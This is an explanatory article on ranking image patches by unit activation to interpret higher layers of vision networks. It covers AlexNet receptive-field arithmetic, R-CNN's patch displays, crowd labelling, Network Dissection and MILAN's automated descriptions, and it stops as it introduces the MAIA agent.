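# Ranking image patches by unit activation: what top-activating regions show about the higher layers of vision networks

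## Units, layers and receptive fields in a vision network

Ranking image patches by unit activation is a method for finding out what a part of a trained vision network responds to. A vision network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and computes an answer, such as "leopard" or "bedroom", in stages. Training adjusts the millions of numbers that govern this computation, but nobody decides in advance what the intermediate results should represent. A unit, which many papers call a neuron, computes one of these results, a single number called its activation for that image. Researchers run many images through the network and look at the regions that activate the unit most. How much those regions can reveal depends on how the unit computes its activation.

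### Convolution, rectification and pooling

The usual worked example is AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their entry won the 2012 ImageNet contest, where its five most probable labels left out the correct one for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is long out of date as a classifier, but it is small enough to work through by hand, and several early studies of top-ranked patches used it or close copies of it.

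The network's first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of small blocks of weights, called kernels or filters. In the first layer, each kernel is 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 deep (red, green and blue). The layer places a kernel over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each of its 363 weights by the pixel value underneath, and adds the products and a learned constant to get one number. It then moves the kernel 4 pixels to the right, a distance called the stride, and repeats the calculation. Once the kernel has covered the whole image, the results form a 55 × 55 grid called a channel, or feature map. The layer has 96 kernels and therefore 96 channels, each showing where in the image something like its kernel appears.

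Next, rectification replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, or max(0, *x*). Without a step like this, there would be no point in stacking convolutions, because two in a row are equivalent to one convolution with a bigger kernel. Max pooling then slides a 3 × 3 window over each channel in steps of 2 and keeps only the largest number in each window, which shrinks the 55 × 55 grid to 27 × 27. Pooling also loses some information about position, because a high number afterwards shows only that the pattern occurred somewhere in the window.

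The second convolutional layer applies kernels of 5 × 5 × 48 to these 27 × 27 grids, just as the first applied its kernels to the image. The depth is 48 rather than 96 because graphics cards of the day had only 3 GB of memory, so the network was split over two of them, and in some layers a kernel takes input only from the channels on its own card. Three more convolutional layers and two more poolings lead to a stage that papers call pool5, because it is the pooling that follows the fifth convolution. The next layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected, which means that each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before, and their units have no position in the image.

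Pool5 illustrates the difference between a unit and its channel. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, count 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 units in the layer, of which only 256 are "functionally unique". The 36 units of a channel apply the same weights to different parts of the image, so if one responds to text, the other 35 also respond to text, each in its own part of the image. Researchers can therefore rank patches once per channel and apply the result to every unit in it. The meaning of "unit" varies between papers, though. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 256 "units" for the same layer, meaning its channels.

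A layer is "higher", or deeper, the more of these operations separate it from the pixels. This definition concerns only architecture, but layers at different depths also respond to different things. Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet's pictures of objects and the other on 2.4 million pictures of 205 kinds of scene. They ran about 208,000 other images through both networks, 100,000 from ImageNet's test set and the rest from a collection of scenes, and picked the 100 images with the highest average activation for each layer. A set of images used this way is called a probe dataset. It need not include any training images, and this one did not.

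At pool2, 55% of the object network's top 100 images came from ImageNet, as did 47% of the scene network's. Both figures are fairly close to ImageNet's 48% share of the probe dataset. At fc7, the figures were 78% and 24%. The lower layers of the two networks thus responded most to a similar mix of images, while the higher layers had specialised in what each network learned to classify. But an average over a whole layer can't show what any single unit responds to.

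### The receptive field and its arithmetic

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect its activation. For a first-layer unit in AlexNet, this is the 11 × 11 pixel square under the kernel. Receptive fields are larger in higher layers because each unit takes input from several units below, whose fields only partly overlap.

To calculate the size of a receptive field, one tracks its width *r* and the jump *j*, the distance in image pixels between the centres of neighbouring units, from layer to layer. Both are 1 for the image itself. In a layer with kernel width *k* and stride *s*, the kernel spans *k* neighbouring inputs with *k* − 1 gaps of *j* pixels between them, so *r* grows by (*k* − 1) × *j*. The layer's own units sit *s* inputs apart, so *j* is then multiplied by *s*. Pooling counts as a layer with its own kernel and stride. Rectification works on one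 number at a time (*k* = 1), so it adds nothing to the width.

| Layer | Kernel *k* | Stride *s* | Jump *j* on entry | Added: (*k* − 1) × *j* | Field *r* in pixels | Size of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 | 27 × 27 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 | 13 × 13 |
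| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 | 6 × 6 |

Most of the growth in receptive field size comes from the jump. The 3 × 3 kernels of conv3 are much smaller than the 11 × 11 kernels of conv1, but adjacent inputs to conv3 are 16 image pixels apart, so conv3 adds 32 pixels to the receptive field's width, compared with 10 for conv1.

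Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the same rule as a single formula for a network of *L* layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For AlexNet up to pool5, the sum is 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 194, and adding 1 gives a receptive field 195 pixels wide. Working down from the unit gives the same width. One pool5 unit draws on a square 3 units wide in conv5. The squares in the layers below are 5, 7, 9, 19, 23 and 47 units wide, and the square in the input image is 195 pixels wide.

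Where the field lies is a separate matter from how big it is. Some layers pad the edges of their input with zeros so that the grid does not shrink, and for units near the border part of the field then falls on padding, outside the picture. With the stride of 32 pixels and total padding of 64 that Araujo and colleagues list for AlexNet, the six pool5 units in a row have fields that begin at pixels −64, −32, 0, 32, 64 and 96. In an image 227 pixels wide, the input size that Girshick and colleagues used, only the third and fourth of these fit inside. So 4 of the 36 units in a channel have the full 195 × 195 square, which is about 74% of the image, while a corner unit has 131 × 131, or a third of it. (Krizhevsky and colleagues give the input as 224 pixels wide. Without padding in the first layer, 227 is the figure that yields 55 positions, and the field sizes are the same either way.)

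A receptive field of 195 pixels is already a weak guide to what activated a unit, and the larger fields of later architectures are even weaker guides. Araujo and colleagues compute 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. The ResNets have connections that skip layers, so there are many paths from the image to a unit, and the path with the largest field determines the unit's receptive field size. These networks typically take images 224 pixels wide, so the receptive field of a unit near the top of a ResNet excludes almost none of the image. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence, however, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the part with real influence fills only a fraction of the field.

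### Tokens and attention

Many newer vision networks are transformers, and these don't slide kernels over the image layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, say of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 squares for an image 224 pixels wide. For each square it keeps a list of several hundred numbers, the token, and every layer updates all the tokens. (Transformer papers call the squares "patches" as well. They are fixed cells of a grid, and have nothing to do with which regions activate a unit.)

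A transformer layer has two steps. In the attention step, the network scores each token against every token in the image, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from all the tokens into the token it is updating. Then a small fully connected network processes each token separately, with the same parameters for every token. Researchers often study the units inside this small network. Each unit has one activation per token, so its activations form a 14 × 14 grid over the image, much like those of a channel in a convolutional network.

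Unlike a convolutional unit, a token in a vision transformer has the whole image as its receptive field from the first layer on, because one attention step lets it depend on every square. The field's size therefore doesn't need to be calculated. The attention weights also change from image to image. A high activation at the token for the top-left square suggests that something in the top-left corner caused it, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

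### Why researchers rank patches instead of reading weights

The first layer is the only one whose weights a researcher can view directly as pictures. Each first-layer kernel in AlexNet is an 11 × 11 grid with three values at each point, the same format as a small colour picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 kernels, which show stripes and edges at various angles and spacings, and blobs of colour. The pictures also show that the kernels on one graphics card became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely specific to it. This split recurred in every training run.

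This stops working at the second layer. A colour picture has three values at each point, but a second-layer kernel has 48 and a third-layer kernel has 256. One could print a third-layer kernel as 256 grey squares of 3 × 3, but each square would show only how much weight the unit gives to one channel in the layer below, and interpreting it would require knowing what that channel responds to. Multiplying the weights through, layer by layer, does not produce a single pixel template that describes the unit for all images, because rectification and pooling pass different values for different images.

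Girshick and colleagues start from this contrast between the easy first layer and the difficult later ones. Instead of examining the weights, they propose treating a single unit as an object detector and displaying the regions on which it scores highest. The weights still determine how the unit behaves, but a person can see that behaviour on real images.

Attribution means tracing a number in the network back to a region of the image. The term is used for two different questions, which region drives a particular hidden unit and which region drives the network's final decision. Zhou and colleagues studied both in the same paper. To study decisions, they took images that the scene network classified correctly and removed labelled objects one at a time until the classification failed. At each step they removed the object whose loss lowered the score of the correct class least. In bedroom images,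 the bed remained in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. To study units, they covered small squares of an image and recorded how much one unit's activation changed.

The image region that activates a hidden unit can differ from the region that matters to the network's final decision. Suppose a unit responds strongly to windows. In a photograph of a bedroom, the window activates the unit, but the network may still classify the picture as a bedroom after someone erases the window. The bed may matter a great deal to the decision without affecting this unit. Ranked patches show what activates the unit, but a claim about the final decision needs further evidence about how later layers use that unit.

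Researchers who work with such rankings disagree about which pixels in a top-ranked patch matter, whether natural patches explain a unit better than synthetic images (pictures made by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly), and whether the top-ranked patches are representative of the unit's other responses. They also disagree about how much the result depends on the probe dataset, and whether single units are the right thing to rank patches for.

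## How patches are ranked for a unit

Girshick and colleagues ranked patches while working on object detection, which means finding the objects in a photograph and drawing a box around each. Their system, R-CNN, picks out about 2,000 rectangles that might contain an object, runs AlexNet on each rectangle separately, and passes the activations to a small classifier for each kind of object. To study a hidden unit, they used its activation as if it were a classifier's score and ranked the rectangles by it. The top-ranked rectangles should show whatever the unit detects, just as a dog classifier's highest-scoring rectangles should show dogs.

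### Regions, warping and sorting

The rectangles, called region proposals, come from a program named selective search. It divides the photograph into small segments of similar colour and texture, merges neighbouring segments step by step, and draws a box around each original and merged segment. It uses no object labels. Girshick and colleagues ran it on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 labelled kinds of object. The test set has 4,952 images, so 2,000 proposals from each make about 10 million regions. The images were held out from training, and a search of the ImageNet data used to train the network found only 38 near-duplicates.

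AlexNet accepts only images of 227 × 227 pixels, so R-CNN stretches each proposal to fit, whatever its size or shape. It first enlarges the box so that the stretched version has 16 pixels of surroundings on every side, which leaves 195 × 195 pixels for the proposal itself. A proposal 100 pixels wide and 50 high is stretched 1.95 times across and 3.9 times down, so everything in it looks twice as tall relative to its width. Girshick and colleagues chose this crude stretching, which they call warping, for detection rather than for studying units. It improved detection by 3 to 5 points over the alternatives they tried.

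The ranked units are in pool5, a reasonable choice because the fully connected layers above it matter less for detection than one might expect. With the network trained only on ImageNet, a detector using pool5 activations had a mean average precision of 44.2 (on a scale from 0 to 100), compared with 44.7 for one using the fully connected layer fc7, although pool5 needs only 6% of the network's parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training on VOC images, widened the gap to 47.3 for pool5 and 54.2 for fc7. The units shown come from the fine-tuned network.

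Each unit gives one activation per region, and sorting these 10 million activations from highest to lowest gives the ranking. A pool5 unit has a fixed position in its channel, so a unit near the top left ranks regions by what is in their top-left part.

### Removing overlapping regions

The sorted list contains many repeats because selective search produces many nearly identical boxes, and when one of them activates a unit strongly, the others usually do too. The top 16 regions could be 16 nearly identical crops of one dog. Girshick and colleagues remove the repeats with non-maximum suppression, a standard step in object detection. It works down the list from the top and drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked region already kept from the same photograph. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, which is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they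 cover together. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

This invented example uses an overlap limit of 0.3. All four boxes are 100 by 100 pixels, and the top edges of the three in the first photograph are at the same height.

| Region | Photograph | Left and right edges | Activation | Overlap with regions already kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 and 100 | 9.0 | none | keep |
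| B | 1 | 10 and 110 | 8.7 | 0.82 with A | drop |
| C | 2 | 0 and 100 | 8.0 | none | keep |
| D | 1 | 60 and 160 | 7.5 | 0.25 with A | keep |

A and B share 9,000 of the 11,000 square pixels they cover together, so their overlap is 0.82. D overlaps B by 0.33, which is more than the limit, but the program removed B before reaching D, so only D's overlap with A counts. A limit of 0.2 would remove D as well. The limit affects which patches a reader sees, and Girshick and colleagues don't say what value they used for their displays.

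The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
inputs: network, unit, images, number to show K, overlap limit T

scored = empty list
for each image:
    for each region that selective search proposes:
        crop = region plus a little context, warped to 227 x 227
        a = activation of the unit when the network runs on crop
        add (a, image, region) to scored

sort scored by a, highest first

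shown = empty list
for each (a, image, region) in scored:
    if region overlaps no shown region of the same image by more than T:
        add (a, image, region) to shown
    if shown has K entries:
        stop
```

### What the displayed units responded to

Girshick and colleagues print the top 16 regions for six pool5 units, each from a different channel, and outline the unit's receptive field in white on every region. The first unit responded to people, the third to red blobs, the fourth to text and the sixth to specular reflections, the bright highlights on shiny surfaces. Another responded to triangular structures with windows. The second unit is the odd one, because its top regions include both dog faces and arrays of dots. Two dark eyes and a nose do form a small array of dots, which may be the connection, but nobody tested this in the paper. (Later papers use the word polysemantic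 for units that respond strongly to several unrelated things.)

Girshick and colleagues say they show separate patches rather than an average in order to see a unit's different "visual modes", meaning the distinct kinds of image that activate it, and to learn which changes leave it active. For the second unit, averaging the pixels of dog faces and dot arrays would give a blur that resembles neither. If a unit's top patches show text in many fonts and colours, for example, the unit probably tolerates changes of font and colour.

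They conclude from these displays that the network combines a small number of units tuned to particular classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. In a distributed representation, many units together encode a property and no single unit stands for an object. The next layer, fc6, can combine these properties in many ways.

The evidence for this modest claim is fairly informal. Girshick and colleagues picked the six units to be representative, and an appendix adds 20 more with 24 regions each, but they don't count how many of the 256 channels are of each kind. The procedure may also bias the result towards objects. Selective search is good at drawing boxes around objects (its proposals cover about 98% of the labelled ones in PASCAL images), so a unit that responds to fur will tend to have whole dogs among its top regions, whereas ranking small squares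 might have shown only fur.

In the conference version of the paper, Girshick and colleagues print each region's activation, scaled so that each unit's strongest region has the value 1.0. All 16 regions for the people unit score at least 0.9, but the values for the dog-and-dot unit and the red-blob unit fall to 0.6 by the fifteenth region. The 16 patches are therefore close to tied for the people unit, while for the other two they range from very strong to middling responses. Readers couldn't see this difference if the patches were shown without their activations.

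### Earlier rankings and who gets the credit

Le, Ranzato and colleagues had already looked at a unit's strongest inputs in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). They trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels, to see whether any unit would learn to detect faces. They then ran 37,000 test images through it, 13,026 of them faces, and measured how well each unit separated faces from everything else. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. They printed the 48 test images that activated this unit most, next to a synthetic image optimised to activate it, and took the two together as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of faces.

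The 48 images are weaker evidence than they seem. Le and colleagues had picked the unit because it separated faces from other things on these same test images, more than a third of which were faces, so the top 48 were very likely to include many faces. They also warn that the most responsive images may suffer from "fitting to noise". The appendix to *Building High-Level Features* gives similar displays for a cat unit and a human-body unit. The top images for the body unit are black and white because its test set contained only black-and-white images.

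Zeiler and Fergus changed whom they credited for ranking patches rather than whole images between two versions of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. In the 2013 version, they credit Donahue and colleagues with visualisations that identify the patches "responsible for strong activations at higher layers in the model". In the version published at the ECCV conference in 2014, they credit Girshick and colleagues in the same sentence instead.

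The later credit looks like the right one. The earlier one almost certainly refers to *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013), which tested whether activations from a network trained on ImageNet are useful for other tasks. Its section on visualising features uses t-SNE, which places each whole image as a point on a flat map, close to images with similar activations. The map shows whether a layer as a whole separates indoor from outdoor scenes, but it doesn't rank patches for a unit. The confusion would be understandable, since Donahue is also the second author of the R-CNN paper, which didn't appear until November 2013.

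Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of channels in each layer and showed the nine patches from ImageNet's validation images that activated each channel most strongly. They paired each patch with a reconstruction made with a deconvnet, which traces an activation back to the pixels.

### Crop first or crop afterwards

R-CNN crops the image first, then runs the network on the crop. Zeiler and Fergus instead ran the network on the whole image, found the position in the channel with the highest activation, and cut out the part of the image that can affect the unit at that position.

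Cropping a patch before running it through the network ensures that nothing outside the crop affects the unit's activation. But the network doesn't normally receive such crops. Warping enlarges a 40-pixel-wide road sign to 195 pixels, nearly five times its original width, and a unit that responds to the enlarged sign might not respond to it in the original scene. Feeding in a small patch at its own size avoids the enlargement but removes the surroundings, so the input to a unit with a large receptive field, as in ResNet-50, would be mostly padding.

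Cropping first is also slow. R-CNN took 13 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time to propose regions and compute their activations, or about 18 hours for the 4,952 test images. Running the network once on the whole image instead gives the activations at every position of every channel.

Cropping images after computing the activations keeps the activations that occur in ordinary use. However, the larger a unit's receptive field, the less the displayed patch shows about what activated it. For a unit high up in a ResNet, the receptive field covers almost the whole image, so cropping removes very little.

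### How many patches, and how many from one image

Non-maximum suppression still allows several patches from one photograph if they don't overlap much, so a picture of a bookshelf could fill half the display for a unit that responds to text. Some researchers therefore keep only the highest-activating patch from each image, which gives more variety but hides how often a pattern occurred in one scene.

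Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, kept one patch per image for a different reason. They wanted to group channels that respond in the same places across many images, so they needed exactly one position per channel and image. They cut each image into a grid of non-overlapping squares, fed each square to the network on its own, and recorded where in the image each channel's strongest square lay.

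The number of patches displayed depends only on space on the page, but it affects whether readers see everything a unit responds to. Suppose that one in ten of a unit's strongest patches shows dot arrays and the rest show dog faces. If the displayed patches were drawn at random from these, a set of nine would include no dots with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%, so a reader would quite often conclude that the unit responds only to dogs. The probability falls to 19% for 16 patches, 8% for 24, and under 1% for 48.

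### Maximum or mean over positions

Girshick and colleagues ranked regions by the activation of a single unit at a fixed position, so they had one number per region. A whole channel produces a grid of activations for each image, which researchers must reduce to one score, usually by taking the maximum or the mean. These two methods can rank the same two images in opposite orders.

For an image 224 pixels wide, each channel in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet is a 7 × 7 grid. A channel might have an activation of 10 at one position in image P and 0 at the other 48, but an activation of 3 at all 49 positions in image Q.

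| | Highest activation | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image P: one peak of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Image Q: 3 everywhere | 3 | 147 | 3 |

P ranks far ahead of Q by maximum activation, but Q ranks first by mean activation, with 3 against 0.2. P would need activations of 10 at 15 of its 49 positions before its mean exceeded Q's. Ranking by the mean therefore favours things that cover much of the image, such as grass, water or a close-up of an animal, while ranking by the maximum favours anything that produces a strong response, even a small face in a crowd. For a channel that detects faces, portraits could top the ranking by mean and group photographs the ranking by maximum.

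Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues sum the absolute values of the activations over the grid. When activations can't be negative and all grids have the same size, this ranks images in the same order as the mean. The maximum occurs at a particular position, so the researcher knows where to crop. The mean describes the image as a whole, so it is natural to display all of it.

These four studies all count as ranking by activation, though they differ in almost every setting:

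| Study | What the network receives | What the score is | What the researchers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | whole test images | activation of one unit | top 48 images |
| Girshick and colleagues | each proposed region alone, warped | activation of one unit in a fixed position | top 16 or 24 regions |
| Zeiler and Fergus | whole images | highest activations in a channel | top 9 patches |
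| Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues | each grid square alone | sum of absolute activations over a channel | top square of each image |

### How researchers run the ranking today

Recent work still ranks patches by activation, but the network is often a transformer, and another model often examines the patches in place of a person. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units whose activations match those of a unit in an independently trained network, and asked whether these shared units are more likely than others to respond to a single thing. Their main test on vision models used the OpenCLIP family, which learns to match images with captions.

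For each unit, they took the 20 images that activated it most and showed them uncropped. With each image they included a map of how active the unit was at each location, and an overlay of that map on the image. This avoids the problem of receptive fields that cover the whole image, but because of attention, the map still may not show what caused the activation.

They then gave the 20 images, maps and overlays to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent visual feature. They did this at each model size for five sets of 100 shared units and five matched sets of other units. This came to about 1,000 units per model, whereas Girshick and colleagues had displayed 26 in total. The proportion of units that GPT-5.4 judged coherent rose with model size among the shared units and fell among the others.

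An automated judge makes it possible to compare whole populations of units, which are too large for anyone to inspect by eye. But the judge receives only the top 20 images, so it can't account for anything the ranking left out. Dravid and colleagues describe the judgement as a proxy and advise reading the results as relative trends between populations.

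## The case that top patches reveal the concepts deeper units detect

Many researchers who rank patches believe that units in the higher layers detect things people have names for, such as dog faces or lamps, and that a unit's top patches show which thing it detects. The early evidence was what people saw in the patches. Researchers have since counted the units people can name, automated the naming, and checked the names against new images.

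### From corners to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus compared the top nine patches for channels in layers 2 to 5 of a network very similar to AlexNet. In layer 2, the patches showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3, they showed text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with one channel for dog faces and another for birds' legs. In layer 5, the patches showed whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs, in poses so varied that the channels probably respond to the objects themselves, or to something that nearly always comes with them.

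Other experiments in the same paper are consistent with this interpretation. Slightly shifting, enlarging or rotating an image changed activations dramatically in the first layer but much less near the top of the network. Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and measured how consistently the activations changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for parts chosen at random. Covering the left eye therefore affects layer 5 in a similar way from dog to dog, as expected if the layer has units for parts of faces. However, the sample is small, and the measurement is for the whole layer rather than any one channel.

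### What crowd workers named

Zhou and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name the units in their object and scene networks, and then counted the results. For each unit (here meaning a channel), the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the active region of each image marked.

Workers named what the images had in common, in their own words, and then marked the images that didn't fit. They also placed the name in one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. They could submit their answers only if they had rejected three planted images that did not belong.

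Zhou and colleagues define a unit's precision as the percentage of its images that fit the name it was given. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a precision above 75%, meaning that more than 45 of their 60 images fitted. Among these units, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. Zeiler and Fergus saw much the same progression, but here the judgements came from people with no stake in the result.

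The scene network had more units for objects than the object network did, although its training labels named only scenes, such as "bedroom". The object network had more units for object parts. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is because scenes consist of objects, so detecting a bed or a lamp helps the network recognise a bedroom. Recognising an object doesn't require detecting other whole objects in the same way.

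In pool5 of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings. Six each detected a particular type of lamp, and nine detected people, at different sizes or doing different things. In the object network, 15 units detected dogs and several more detected dogs' legs or bodies, which makes sense because ImageNet has many classes of animal.

Zhou and colleagues then asked why the scene network had developed units for these objects rather than others. They used 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, in which people had labelled the objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with how many kinds of scene it was the most informative object for recognising. Squaring these correlations shows that frequency on its own accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of units, and usefulness on its own for about 71%.

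The second correlation, between the workers' answers and the objects that best distinguish scenes, is probably the best evidence in the study. Workers can find a theme in almost any set of pictures, and doing that here would have made common objects turn up often in their answers. The match with distinguishing objects is harder to explain this way, because the workers had no reason to think about which objects distinguish scenes.

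However, 115 of the 256 pool5 units in the scene network did not detect an object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may not have finished learning, or that these units represent textures or parts, and they say they can't rule out that it uses other representations alongside objects. Workers also judged each name on the same 60 images they had used to choose it. High precision for a lamp unit, for example, therefore means only that most of its top images contain a lamp, not that the unit responds to most lamps.

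### Matching units to labelled pixels

Asking people to look at 60 images for every unit is slow, and different people use different words. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with Broden, a dataset in which people had already labelled the pixels. Broden combines several existing collections and covers more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The method measures how closely the regions where a channel is highly active match the pixels labelled with each concept.

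It first runs all the images through the network and finds the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. This number, *T*, is the channel's threshold. Next, it enlarges the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image, filling in the gaps by interpolation, and marks every pixel where the value is at least *T*. The marked pixels form a mask *M*. For a concept *c*, such as "lamp", the labelled pixels form another mask, *L*. The score for channel *k* is the overlap between the two masks, added up over the images *x*:

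$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the same intersection over union that Girshick and colleagues used to remove overlapping boxes, but calculated over pixels pooled across many images. The sum leaves out images that have no labels of the relevant type. For example, if the concept is an object, it leaves out images without any labelled objects. The following invented example uses three images and the concept "lamp".

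| Image | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a lamp | 600 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Office with a lamp | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Kitchen with a bright window | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | 1,500 |

The score is 300 / 1,500 = 0.20. It is lower because the channel missed the office lamp and responded to the kitchen window, so it reflects some mistakes that a display of top patches doesn't show.

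Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, and they label it with the highest-scoring concept. This is a low bar, because an active area and a labelled area of the same size score 0.04 when only about 8% of each overlaps. They report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them, so the comparisons between networks are more trustworthy than the counts.

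The 0.5% threshold also limits the score for very common things. Suppose black covers 20% of all pixels. Even if every active pixel is black, the overlap can't be much more than 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, so no channel could count as a detector for black.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the top 15 images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They first selected the units for which people agreed with a label that human annotators had written for the earlier study of scene networks. For these units, they compared how often people accepted the automatic label with how often a second group accepted the human one.

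| Layer | Units with an agreed human label | Human label accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Both kinds of label did best at conv5, which supports the view that higher units are the ones that detect nameable things. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures. More generally, the method can only produce labels that are in its dataset. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk".

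Bau and colleagues compared networks by how many different concepts their units matched. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers of AlexNet, and more objects and parts appeared at conv5. Retraining the network from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never received colour as an input. Random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, which bears on whether single units are the right thing to study.

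### Writing a sentence from the top regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a real unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass on its own. A fixed list of concepts has no good label for this unit. The paper's method, MILAN, instead generates a short description in ordinary English.

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a unit most, and masks them so that only the regions with activations in the unit's top 1% count. The set of masked images is *E*. One model, trained on descriptions that people wrote for such sets, estimates the probability *p*(*d* | *E*) that a person would describe this set with the words *d*. A second model estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN considers 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest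 score:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term favours specific descriptions over vague ones. Suppose that people would write "animals" for this set with probability 0.10 and for an arbitrary unit with probability 0.05, while for "grass near animals" the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70, and "grass near animals" scores −3.22 + 1.84 = −1.38. The specific description wins, although people would write it less often. (These probabilities are made up.)

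Hernandez and colleagues trained the two models on descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people describing each unit. They then tested MILAN on networks left out of the training data, comparing its descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. The comparison somewhat favours MILAN, because it learned from the same kind of sentences it was tested against and Network Dissection can only name a concept.

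Some of MILAN's mistakes are quite bad. It described a unit that responds to brass instruments, among other yellow and green things, as "noodle dishes", and it missed the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's reliance on human descriptions also makes it hard to use on very different material. Other methods soon scored higher. *DeViL* (2023) used the same human descriptions and reports an average BERTScore of 0.362 for MILAN, and about 0.38 for both its own method and an existing image captioner.

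Hernandez and colleagues argue that such descriptions should be judged by whether people can use them. They trained a network on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The network was 58.8% accurate on test images with random names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units the researchers examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units chosen in the same way, but without the descriptions, raised it by less than one point.

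This is stronger evidence than a good match with human wording, because the descriptions identified units that affected the network's decisions. The gain is slightly inflated, since Hernandez and colleagues used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting units. When they didn't use those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" also used MILAN to audit networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. Across 12 network designs, MILAN found 213 face units after ordinary training and 142, only a third fewer, after training on blurred images. Some of the 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

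### Models that test their own labels

MILAN processes the top images once and writes its answer. A human researcher would normally form a guess and then try to prove it wrong. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA, a system that also tests its guesses. It gives GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, tools it can call by writing short Python programs.

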